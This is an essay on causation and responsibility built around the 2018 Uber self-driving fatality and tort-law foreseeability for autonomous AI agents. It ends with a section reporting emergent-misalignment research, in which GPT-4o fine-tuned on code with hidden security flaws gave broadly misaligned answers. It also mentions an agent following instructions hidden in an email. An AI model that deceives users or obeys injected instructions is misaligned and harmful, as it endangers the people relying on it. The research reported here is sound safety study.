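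The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because the design gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. If the label had lasted, the software could still have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about the role of the crosswalk. In one passage it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it describes software that could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and made no allowance for jaywalking.

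The rules for braking left little chance of correcting a late prediction. Uber defined an emergency as needing to slow by more than 7 metres per second every second (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity), or to increase the braking faster than a set rate, to avoid a collision. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second and gave the operator no alert. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it, too late for braking within the limits to prevent the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

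Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it changed to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones in less than a year. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used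 the same frequencies.

### Five statements of the cause

The table below gives five true statements about why Herzberg died. The first three describe the car alone, at different levels, and the last two also cover the operator and the company.

| Description | What happened | What would have had to differ | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The brakes received no command for hard braking | Strong braking more than a second before impact | Engineers through the code, Vasquez through the pedal |
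| Algorithm | The software dropped earlier positions when a label changed, and had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Path prediction that kept the positions and allowed for the goal | Uber's engineers, who later made both changes |
| Function | The car did not brake in time for a person crossing away from a crosswalk | Any system that did so, perhaps including Volvo's | Uber's engineers, and the managers who decided what was ready for public roads |
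| Car and operator | Vasquez was watching her phone while the software failed to brake | An operator who watched the road and braked | Vasquez and her supervisors |
| Company | Uber relied on one poorly supervised person as its backup | A second operator, regular checks of the videos, or both | Uber's managers, and Arizona officials who could have required a safety plan |

NTSB investigators found no fault in the car's brakes, and its software recorded no sensor or system failure. The car failed to brake because of how it was designed, and someone who knew the design could have worked out that this was possible.

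The evidence for the alternatives is uneven. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of her movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly. No comparable test exists for a second operator, who might have been watching the road or making notes on a computer.

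### Interventions, proportionality and program explanation

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. The simulations come close to such interventions, since the engineers changed the car's software or braking while keeping the road and the pedestrian as they were. All five statements plausibly describe causes by this standard, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

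It does correct hasty claims about causes. Removing the one-second delay, which seems an obvious cause of Herzberg's death, would probably not have saved her if Uber had changed nothing else. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could not have prevented the collision within its limits on braking, so it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowing. Vasquez would have needed about 2.1 seconds to stop the car even with maximum braking. Removing the delay could have mattered if Uber had also relaxed those limits and allowed the software to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Woodward can still call the delay a contributing cause, because changing it makes a difference when other variables have suitable values. Uber's simulation cannot separate these contributions, since it tested a new version of the software rather than one change at a time.

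Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a way to choose between descriptions. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Its being coloured is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his terms, a cause C must be both enough and required for an effect E:

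- C is enough if E would still have happened had C occurred in a different specific way.
- C is required if E would not have happened had only something more general than C occurred.

The exact sequence of labels and brake pressures is too specific, like the scarlet, because Herzberg would presumably have died even if the "bicycle" label had appeared a tenth of a second earlier. "The car was moving" is too general, like being coloured, because a moving car that braked in time would have missed her. "The car did not brake hard in time" falls between the two and seems proportional to her death.

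Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related idea in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They call F a difference-making cause of G if G is present in the closest possible situations where F is present, and absent in the closest possible situations where F is absent.

Let F be the lack of timely hard braking, R the exact run of code that realised it, and G Herzberg's death. F meets both conditions. R meets the first, but it fails the second if a slightly different run of code would also have failed to brake. List and Menzies prove more generally that if F is a difference-making cause of G, and G would still have occurred if F had been realised slightly differently, then F's actual realiser is not a difference-making cause of G. But if any slight change to R would have saved Herzberg, R would also count as a cause. The labels changed so often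 that it is hard to tell how close the software came to a correct prediction. A pedestrian label that lasted from 3.9 seconds before impact might have led to braking. Whether that possibility is close enough to count depends on how the software usually behaved, and one recorded run is not enough to establish that.

In *Program Explanation* (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit set a weaker requirement for a higher-level cause. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break it, but the water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecules will strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature programs for the cracking, much as a computer program can ensure a result without doing the physical work itself. In the same way, the lack of any allowance for jaywalking helped to program for the collision. It made some wrong prediction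 by the software more likely, without determining which one.

They apply the idea to societies too. A rise in unemployment can explain a rise in crime without identifying the people who will commit it. Uber's practices similarly help explain why some operator would stop watching the road, though not why it was Vasquez. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automated systems very poorly and detect failures less well when failures are rare. On any single trip a fatal crash was still very unlikely, so Uber's practices programmed at most for a crash at some point in a long series of tests. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, described the sequence of events in a separate statement as "predictable except for the exact time and place".

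### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim denied that higher-level properties could be causes in their own right. His exclusion argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) concerned mental properties, but one can apply it to the car. The physical state of the car's processors and brakes was sufficient for it to keep moving. Suppose that its function-level property, not braking in time for people who cross away from a crosswalk, depends on that physical state but is distinct from it. If this property were also sufficient, the car's motion would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment. Kim thought it absurd that every effect of a higher-level property should have two such causes. The physical state must therefore be the cause, unless the higher-level property is identical with it.

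One reply is that the gunmen are a poor comparison, because either could have fired without the other, whereas the car could not have failed to brake without being in some physical state that amounted to not braking. List and Menzies go further and argue that a function-level cause can exclude the lower-level state that realises it, so exclusion sometimes favours the higher level.

Michael Baumgartner objected to Woodward's account in 2009, arguing that a proper test of a higher-level cause would require changing it while holding fixed the physical state that realises it, which is impossible. Woodward replied that an experimenter who changes a variable need not hold fixed whatever realises it. This seems right for the car, since nobody could make it brake for pedestrians without changing anything physical in it.

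Kim thought that difference-making was too weak a notion of causation, and that a cause has to produce its effect, as a push produces motion. Tempe is an awkward case for this view because the most important causes on the NTSB's account are absences. Vasquez failed to watch the road and the software failed to brake, but neither failure pushed the car. If only production counts, the car's momentum helped to cause the death and the lack of braking did not. Some philosophers accept this, including Helen Beebee, who argues that absences can help to explain events without causing them. But negligence often consists of failing to do something, so a theory that excludes absences is of limited use for assigning responsibility.

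Kim could also count the car's function among the causes. He thought that when a property is defined by what something does, each instance of it is identical with its realiser, so the two cannot compete. In any case, his argument concerns levels of description, not how much of the situation an explanation covers. The software's state did not realise Vasquez's inattention, so a complete physical description of the car would not exclude her as a cause.

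### Which contrast?

Proportionality seemed to favour the function level only because the question was why the car hit Herzberg rather than stopping in time. If the question is why the software predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that she would travel along the left lane rather than across it, the right answer is at the algorithm level and includes the "bicycle" label and its goal. If the question is why the car was travelling at 39 mph rather than 44, the answer is mainly that it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

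About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, and nothing happened. The crash happened on the second loop of the route rather than the first because Herzberg was crossing, since Vasquez was inattentive both times. But to explain why Vasquez did not brake when an attentive operator would have, we would cite her inattention and treat Herzberg's presence as part of the background.

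Laura Franklin-Hall raised the general problem in a 2016 paper on high-level explanation. If we compare the scarlet triangle only with a blue one, "scarlet rather than blue" explains the pigeon's behaviour perfectly well, and proportionality no longer gives a reason to prefer "red". A defender of proportionality can answer that the comparison leaves out crimson and other shades of red, and that a good explanation should cover all the relevant alternatives. This is a reasonable answer about levels, because an engineer who wants to prevent the next death needs to know about every route to a failure to brake, not just the sequence of labels from the night of the crash.

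But before anyone can use proportionality to pick a level, they have to decide which alternatives are relevant, and that depends on what they want to explain or prevent. Even then, they can't use it to choose between Vasquez and Uber, because her inattention is neither a more general nor a more specific version of the company's poor supervision.

### Blame and the legal decisions

The best explanation of a death need not identify anyone who deserves blame for it. Herzberg's crossing explains why the second loop ended in a crash and the first did not, and the NTSB lists it as a contributing factor, noting that she had taken methamphetamine. But her crossing does not excuse the operator, whose job was to watch for people in the road, or the company, which had trained its operators to expect them.

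The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight and its failure to deal with operators' complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB does not assign fault, so these findings did not rank blame, and US law bars its accident reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages from the accident.

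Blame depends on what people had a duty to do, what they could have expected and what they could control. Vasquez knew the rule about phones and could have watched the road. She needed to know only that the car might fail to brake, not how its software labelled objects or predicted their paths. Uber's managers could expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and the company's training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. They also knew that operators used their phones, and could have kept a second person in the car. They could not have predicted the sequence of labels that night, but they needed to foresee only the type of harm.

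Prosecutors considered Uber first. The law firm Jones Day (2019) reports that the case moved from Maricopa County to Yavapai County because Maricopa had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In a March 2019 letter returning the case, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear which description of Uber's conduct she relied on. She recommended that experts work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". That question is about a human's view of the road, and the software's algorithm has no bearing on it. The NTSB did not adopt its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months after her letter.

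Uber also settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether the company had been negligent, and under what description.

In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through a gross failure to perceive a serious risk. To convict her, they would have had to show that her inattention caused the death, but not why the software failed. The case ended without a verdict in July 2023, when she pleaded guilty to the reduced charge of endangerment (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The judge, David Garbarino, sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

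Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require a death, so the description of the offence in the plea no longer included Herzberg's death. But a reckless person must be aware of a risk and disregard it, whereas a negligent person may not have noticed it. The lesser offence therefore involved a more serious claim about Vasquez's state of mind.

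*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's timings weaken this defence, since an attentive operator would have had at least two seconds to respond, but they do not affect the separate complaint that Uber relied on one person for a task that people are known to do badly. Because Uber settled and faced no charges, no trial tested that complaint against the company.

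## A 2026 proposal to judge foreseeability by category of harm

If Elaine Herzberg's family had taken Uber to court instead of settling, the two sides would probably have described her death differently. The family could have said that a car with unfinished software hit someone crossing the road. Uber could have explained how its software kept changing its label for her and so mispredicted her path. Both descriptions are true, but a jury would find the accident much more foreseeable under the family's description than under Uber's.

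In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the legal scholar Abungu (2026) expects the same contest in lawsuits over injuries by autonomous AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. Plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, and defendants will describe the particular chain of events. If the court accepts the defendant's description, the claim will probably fail. The agents' opacity strengthens this defence, because people cannot anticipate steps they do not understand. Abungu wants US courts to settle part of the contest in advance by recognising a broad category of harm as foreseeable.

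### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

A plaintiff who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and in fact caused an injury. She must also show proximate cause, which limits the consequences for which the defendant is responsible. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the other two.

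At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely and severe the foreseeable harms were and what precautions the defendant could have taken. The exact injury does not matter. Abungu borrows an example from Jonathan Cardi, a tort scholar, in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent because they took the same risks. At the proximate cause stage, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A plaintiff can lose at this point because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

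States differ most over duty. Cardi surveyed their case law in 2011 and found that most courts asked whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable. A few consistently asked only whether the defendant's conduct had created some general range of harm. Arizona is among the states that have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, so Uber would have had to present its account of the labels to the jury.

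### Abstraction choices

Many legal scholars think AI systems are too opaque and autonomous for ordinary negligence law. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its own builders cannot. Mark Chinen argues that continued learning breaks the link between any human decision and the harm, which would leave a responsibility gap. Abungu replies that opacity and autonomy result from what he calls developers' abstraction choices.

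Abungu takes the idea from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers abstract a component when they specify only its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, which is a function-level description. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, the developer of a neural network specifies what it should achieve, and training determines the steps. With reinforcement learning, she sets a reward and the system learns how to obtain it. She could have used a decision tree or written rules, whose steps people can read, but she wanted better performance. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for her to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that she engineered.

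One objection is that opacity comes from the complexity of these systems, whatever their developers intend. Abungu answers that developers still choose to use such a complex design and to ignore its known risks. Another objection is that methods used by the whole industry must be reasonable. This is weak, because courts have often held that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

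The argument gives a good reason to make developers pay for surprises, but it doesn't show that they could have foreseen them. If a developer should pay because she chose an unpredictable design, it is hard to see why foreseeability should matter. The same reasoning would support strict liability, under which she pays however careful she was, and Abungu accepts that many arguments for strict liability apply here. Developers also have less choice than he suggests, because no decision tree can do what a modern agent does. Often a developer could only build an opaque agent or build none. Building one may still be negligent, but someone would have to show that its risks outweighed its benefits.

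### The three-part framework

Under Abungu's framework, courts would keep existing law where it already makes foreseeability easy for plaintiffs to establish. At the duty stage, they would judge foreseeability by the general category of harm instead of examining the detailed facts. They would leave breach and proximate cause to juries, who would still examine the facts of each case.

The category includes any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The proposal would change nothing in Oregon, where courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for reasons of policy, and Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national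 security. The largest change would come in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts before finding a duty.

Abungu gives the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for an operation, and the patient dies. In a state that examines the facts at the duty stage, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed that no reasonable developer could have anticipated this, the case would end before reaching a jury. Under his proposal, the judge would ask only whether the death fell within the category. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that this death was not a foreseeable result of its conduct.

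The defendant could therefore use the detailed description again at the proximate cause stage, where an unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim. Abungu believes the law at that stage is fair to both sides, but he bases this on the standards juries are supposed to apply, not on a study of their verdicts. His proposal would let more plaintiffs reach a jury, but the jury would have little more guidance than before on how to describe what happened.

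He also limits the proposal to personal injury, arguing that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. It applies only when the defendant is the developer, and only to agents at the top two levels of Margaret Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale. Agents at the lower of these two levels can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has set. Those at the highest level can write and run their own code without human prompting, and Abungu knew of none that was publicly available. The proposal would probably not cover an ordinary chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

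### Three cases about types of harm

Courts had trouble deciding how broad such categories should be long before AI agents existed. In 1951, engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. Hot metal fell on floating cotton waste, which set fire to the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. He also found that the oil had fouled the wharf's slipways, and the charterers could have foreseen that damage. In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the charterers were not liable for the fire. It treated fire and fouling as different types of damage. The wharf's owners would have won if it had asked only whether spilled oil might damage a wharf.

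In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords ruled in his favour, holding that the relevant type of harm was burns from a lamp, which anyone could have expected if children played there.

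*Doughty v Turner* came soon afterwards. A factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten liquid at about 800°C. The splash injured nobody. But a minute or two later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover that released water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid over Doughty, who was standing nearby. Nobody in the industry had known this could happen. The Court of Appeal accepted that burns from a splash were foreseeable, but it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and Doughty lost. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had regarded the explosion in Edinburgh as a variation on the danger from a lamp, but he refused to regard the eruption as a variation on the danger from a splash.

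| Case | Description the court used | Result | Another true description | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Damage by fire | Charterers not liable | Damage to a wharf from spilled oil | Charterers liable |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Defendant liable | Injury from exploding paraffin vapour | Defendant not liable |
| *Doughty* | Burns from a chemical eruption | Employer not liable | Burns from hot liquid after a cover falls in | Employer liable |

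In *Foreseeability Conventions*, Witt and Savige trace the general criticism to Clarence Morris, who taught tort law in the mid-twentieth century. Morris thought that a few accidents are so typical that any jury would call them foreseeable, and a few so freakish that none would. In all other cases, he thought, the result depends on whether the court describes the accident generally or in detail, and he found "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts".

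### Why broader descriptions are easier to foresee

Probability theory explains the pattern, because a description must be at least as probable as any narrower description that entails it. "The boy suffers burns when paraffin vapour explodes" entails "the boy suffers burns", so burns of any kind are at least as probable as burns from an explosion. They may be much more probable, because a lamp can burn someone in other ways.

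Suppose that an agent could injure someone through any of a million independent chains of events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that none of them occurs is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 63%. After any accident, the developer could truthfully say that this particular chain had been almost impossible. If that were a defence, she would win every case, even though an injury of some kind had been more likely than not.

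The figure depends on how many chains there are and whether they are independent. With only a thousand chains, the chance of any injury would be about 0.1%. In a real agent, one flaw may make many chains possible at once, so their probabilities will rarely be independent. A harm described broadly is at least as probable as the same harm described narrowly, but a plaintiff still needs evidence that injuries of that sort were reasonably likely.

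She can also go too far. "Something will go wrong" is almost certainly true of any product that millions of people use, but it doesn't help anyone to choose a precaution. Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) shows why. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

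B < P × L

To use it, she has to know roughly how bad the harm would be and how much the precaution would reduce its probability. Uber could have made its software allow for jaywalking and checked the videos of its operators every day. Something would still have been likely to go wrong at some point, but both precautions would have made a car less likely to fail to brake for a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. A category can guide the choice of precautions only if it is specific enough for the precaution to change its probability, and general enough to include every chain of events that the precaution would interrupt. This resembles Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect.

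Abungu's category is much closer to "something will go wrong" than to a description of a particular danger. That may be acceptable at the duty stage, where the only purpose is to decide which claims deserve a full hearing. A jury deciding whether the hospital agent's developer was careless needs something narrower, such as the risk that the agent would move urgent patients down the list. Requiring a doctor to approve any such move would address that risk whatever caused the agent's error.

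### Moore's objection and the harm-within-the-risk test

The philosopher Michael Moore thinks that choosing better categories will not fix the problem with foreseeability. According to Witt and Savige, his objection in *Placing Blame* (1997) is that any event has a huge number of true descriptions and the verdict changes with the description, not that the word "foreseeable" is ambiguous or vague. They connect this with Davidson's point that the more detail a description of a cause includes, the more likely that cause is to be sufficient for the effect, and the less likely it is to be necessary.

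Many lawyers have hoped to choose the right description by asking why the defendant's conduct was negligent. Under this "harm-within-the-risk" test, the defendant is liable only if the harm is of the type whose risk made the conduct negligent and the victim belongs to the class of people at risk. Lawyers often trace the test to *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner had broken a law that required separate pens for animals on board. A storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea, and pens would arguably have saved them. The plaintiff lost because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals.

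Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, use logical notation to show what the test adds. They write "person x is negligent" as Nx, a property of x alone. The full test requires a relation between three things, Nxyz, which means that x is negligent to person y with respect to harm z. A shipowner who provided no pens would be negligent to the sheep's owner with respect to disease but not with respect to drowning.

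Hurd and Moore's main objection is that no particular risk makes conduct negligent. A reasonable person who applies Hand's formula has to add up all the harms that a precaution might prevent and all the costs of taking it. Hand had considered whether a barge owner should have kept a worker on board. Hurd and Moore point out that such a worker might have prevented collisions, sinkings, deaths or floods, but might also have got drunk and damaged the barge. Any harm that happened must have had some probability beforehand, so it belongs in the total, which means that every harm is within the risk and the test excludes nothing.

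A defender could reply that a risk should count only if it would have been enough on its own to make the conduct negligent. This reply has a problem when many small risks add up. Suppose that a precaution costs $100 and would remove ten separate risks, each with an expected loss of $15. Omitting it is negligent because the total expected loss of $150 exceeds the cost of the precaution, but none of the ten risks would be enough on its own. Under the defender's rule, the defendant would pay for none of the harms that her negligence caused. This matters for AI agents because their developers may face a great many possible failures, each of them unlikely.

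Hurd and Moore's other conceptual objection is that the test does not solve the problem of description. Witt and Savige illustrate the problem with a 1959 flood in Buffalo, New York. A badly moored cargo ship broke loose, hit a second ship, and drifted with it into a drawbridge whose operator had gone to a tavern. The ships blocked the river, which flooded property for miles upstream. The flood falls within the risk of careless mooring if that risk is described as damage to property, but not if it is described as a collision. Judge Henry Friendly preferred the broader description and found for the owners of the flooded property.

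Hurd and Moore also object on moral grounds, because the test lets blameworthy people avoid paying for harms they caused. Some scholars accept this result, including Benjamin Zipursky, who defends the rule that a person can act wrongfully and injure someone without owing that victim compensation.

According to Witt and Savige, Moore still finds foreseeability useful for deciding breach, meaning whether somebody was negligent in the first place. His view makes mathematical sense, because regrouping risks doesn't change their total expected loss. Ten separate risks with expected losses of $15 each add up to $150, and a single category containing all ten has the same expected loss. The choice of description becomes decisive only when a court compares one actual injury with the risks, as it does at the proximate cause stage. Witt and Savige think Moore is too optimistic even about breach, because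 somebody still has to decide which harms a reasonable person would have included in the total.

### Conventions about how to describe an accident

Witt and Savige accept most of this criticism but ask why courts still rely on foreseeability after more than a century of such objections. They answer that lawyers, judges and juries have developed conventions for the cases that keep coming up. Some conventions set how much detail a court uses. Courts describe events broadly in tort cases and in much more detail in contract cases, which is why people who sue in tort can usually recover for more remote losses, although the two tests use almost the same words. Other conventions settle the answer for a whole class of cases. For instance, courts treat a person injured while trying to rescue an accident victim as foreseeable, without asking whether anyone could have expected a rescuer.

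Moore had anticipated this kind of reply. The same conflagration can be described as a fire, a hot fire or a hot yellow fire, and he doubts that any convention could pick out one of these descriptions. Where conventions do exist, they may conflict, as the categories "property damage" and "ship collision" do in the Buffalo case. People also sort events in ways that have no moral importance, such as by what is easy to remember.

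Witt and Savige reply that courts never face every possible description. The plaintiff offers one and the defendant another, and the court chooses between them based on the purposes of tort law, such as deterring carelessness and spreading losses. Its choice then guides later courts. This explains how judges manage in practice, but reducing the choice to two descriptions does not show which is better. In Abungu's cases, the court will still have to choose between the plaintiff's broad description and the defendant's narrow one.

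The parties may also choose their descriptions for tactical reasons. The owners of the burned wharf in Sydney had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders would then have been careless to carry on working. Under New South Wales law at the time, that carelessness would have defeated their claim entirely. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire did not have this problem. In their case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, the Privy Council decided that a reasonable engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. As Hurd and Moore note, it weighed that risk against the gravity of the harm and the ease of preventing it. The shipowners won in 1966, five years after the wharf owners had lost.

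Witt and Savige admit that conventions help little with events that are new or do not recur. Judge Friendly had no convention for ships that dam a river and flood a city, and courts have not decided a long series of cases about autonomous agents. Abungu is in effect proposing a convention before the cases exist. If courts adopted it, judges would no longer have to argue about descriptions at the duty stage. But Witt and Savige defend conventions partly because these conventions develop from earlier decisions. Abungu's category is new, so he has to rely instead on his argument that developers chose unpredictable designs.

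### Grouping harms by precaution

Another reply to Moore is to put harms in the same category if the same precaution would address them. Abungu imagines an agent that controls the appliances in someone's home. It turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, a nearby object catches fire, and the resident is burned. The agent might do this because it misread a calendar, misunderstood a request or followed instructions hidden in an email. Requiring the resident's confirmation before the agent turns on anything hot would stop it in all three cases. The harms would therefore belong to one category, and the developer could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that nobody had anticipated the email.

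This approach replaces some of the argument about words with a factual question that engineers can test, much as Uber tested whether its later software would have braked for Herzberg. It also explains why a category should not be too broad, since no single precaution addresses everything that could go wrong with an agent.

It would not reproduce all the decisions in the older cases. Handling the oil carefully would have prevented both the fouling and the fire, so the wharf's owners would have won in 1961. Guarding the manhole would have prevented both an ordinary burn and the explosion, which agrees with *Hughes*. The answer in *Doughty* depends on which precaution one considers. Securing the cover would have prevented both the splash and the eruption, but keeping people away from the vat for a few seconds would have protected them only from the splash. In *Gorris*, pens would have both limited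 the spread of disease and kept the sheep on the ship, so the shipowner would have had to pay.

A supporter could avoid that last result by counting only the harms that gave the defendant a reason to take the precaution. But this brings back the harm-within-the-risk test, along with Hurd and Moore's objection that every possible harm is part of the reason. Grouping harms by precaution is better for deciding what a developer should have done than for limiting what she must pay for.

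### Weil, Herbosch and Rane on AI

Other writers on AI also favour general descriptions but disagree about where and how much the law should change. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil applies this at the proximate cause stage, where Abungu's plaintiffs could still lose. He recognises that courts may disagree about complex alignment failures and malicious misuse, since both could take unfamiliar forms.

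Maarten Herbosch argues that existing negligence law needs refinement, not replacement. He considers it enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Including users matters because they may know things the developer does not, such as which of a hospital's patients cannot wait. Abungu agrees with both writers that opacity should not be a defence, but thinks neither fully explains why courts should respond to unpredictability by widening the range of foreseeable harm. His argument from abstraction choices is meant to provide that explanation.

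Rane argues that what developers can foresee depends on how diligently they investigate. Weil, Herbosch and Abungu mainly discuss how broadly to describe a harm, but even a narrowly described harm can be foreseeable to someone who has run the right test. A developer who finds in testing that her agent sometimes turns on a stove at night can foresee that specific behaviour. If she never tests the agent, the behaviour may surprise her, and a court that considered only what she knew would reward her for not testing.

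The difficulty is deciding how much investigation is enough. Hurd and Moore observe that a reasonable person stops calculating risks when further calculation is no longer worth the effort. The employer in *Doughty* had little reason to test one of its covers by heating it, since factories had used such covers for years without trouble. By contrast, the developer of an autonomous agent knows that such systems behave in ways their makers did not expect. Abungu's point about abstraction choices is a better argument for expecting more investigation than for relaxing the test of foreseeability. Someone who chooses a design she cannot read has more reason to test it before release, and a jury can treat her failure to do so as a breach. But she can test only for failures that somebody has thought to look for, so a diligent developer may still miss some.

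## A model trained on insecure code that misbehaved in general

In 2024 Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, discovered by accident that a model it had trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The group was testing how well language models understand their own workings. When asked about its limitations, the model described its habit of writing insecure code. It also rated its own alignment as poor. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, then tried questions unrelated to code. When he asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis.

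Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and the title is now the name for broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task. Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the experiments in interviews on the podcasts AXRP (2025) and 80,000 Hours.

### The data and the controls

The group fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users seemed inexperienced and had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions many times and used another language model to score its answers.

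| Further training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none in thousands of answers |
| Code with undisclosed flaws | 6% on questions fixed in advance, 20% on eight questions chosen later |
| The same requests with secure code | 1% or 2% at most |
| Flawed code that the user had asked for | Far fewer than with undisclosed flaws |

The insecure-code model was inconsistent. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, so its misbehaviour was not simply the result of lost ability. Weaker models misbehaved much less after the same training, while GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, misbehaved considerably more.

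The last row of the table is the most informative. In that version, the user asks for code with a vulnerability, for example for a computer security class. The model still learns to write flawed code, but most of the misalignment disappears. The researchers changed the apparent purpose of the code and left the rest of the data much as it was, which comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense.

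The function-level description "it writes code with security flaws" fits both models, so it cannot explain why only one of them praised Nazis. Adding the requests to the description would distinguish the models, but would give no reason to expect different answers to questions about dinner parties. An intentional description does give a reason, because hiding flaws from a beginner is deceptive, while supplying them for a class is helpful. Evans suspects that weaker models misbehaved less partly because they did not represent what was wrong with the undisclosed flaws. He also mentions an exception to the result, which his group calls "conditional misalignment", so stating a legitimate purpose does not remove the problem under all conditions.

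### Changes in the weights

At the mechanism level, fine-tuning adjusted GPT-4o's weights until flawed code became more probable. Anyone could have predicted from this that the model would write flawed code, but not that it would sometimes name Nazi leaders when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

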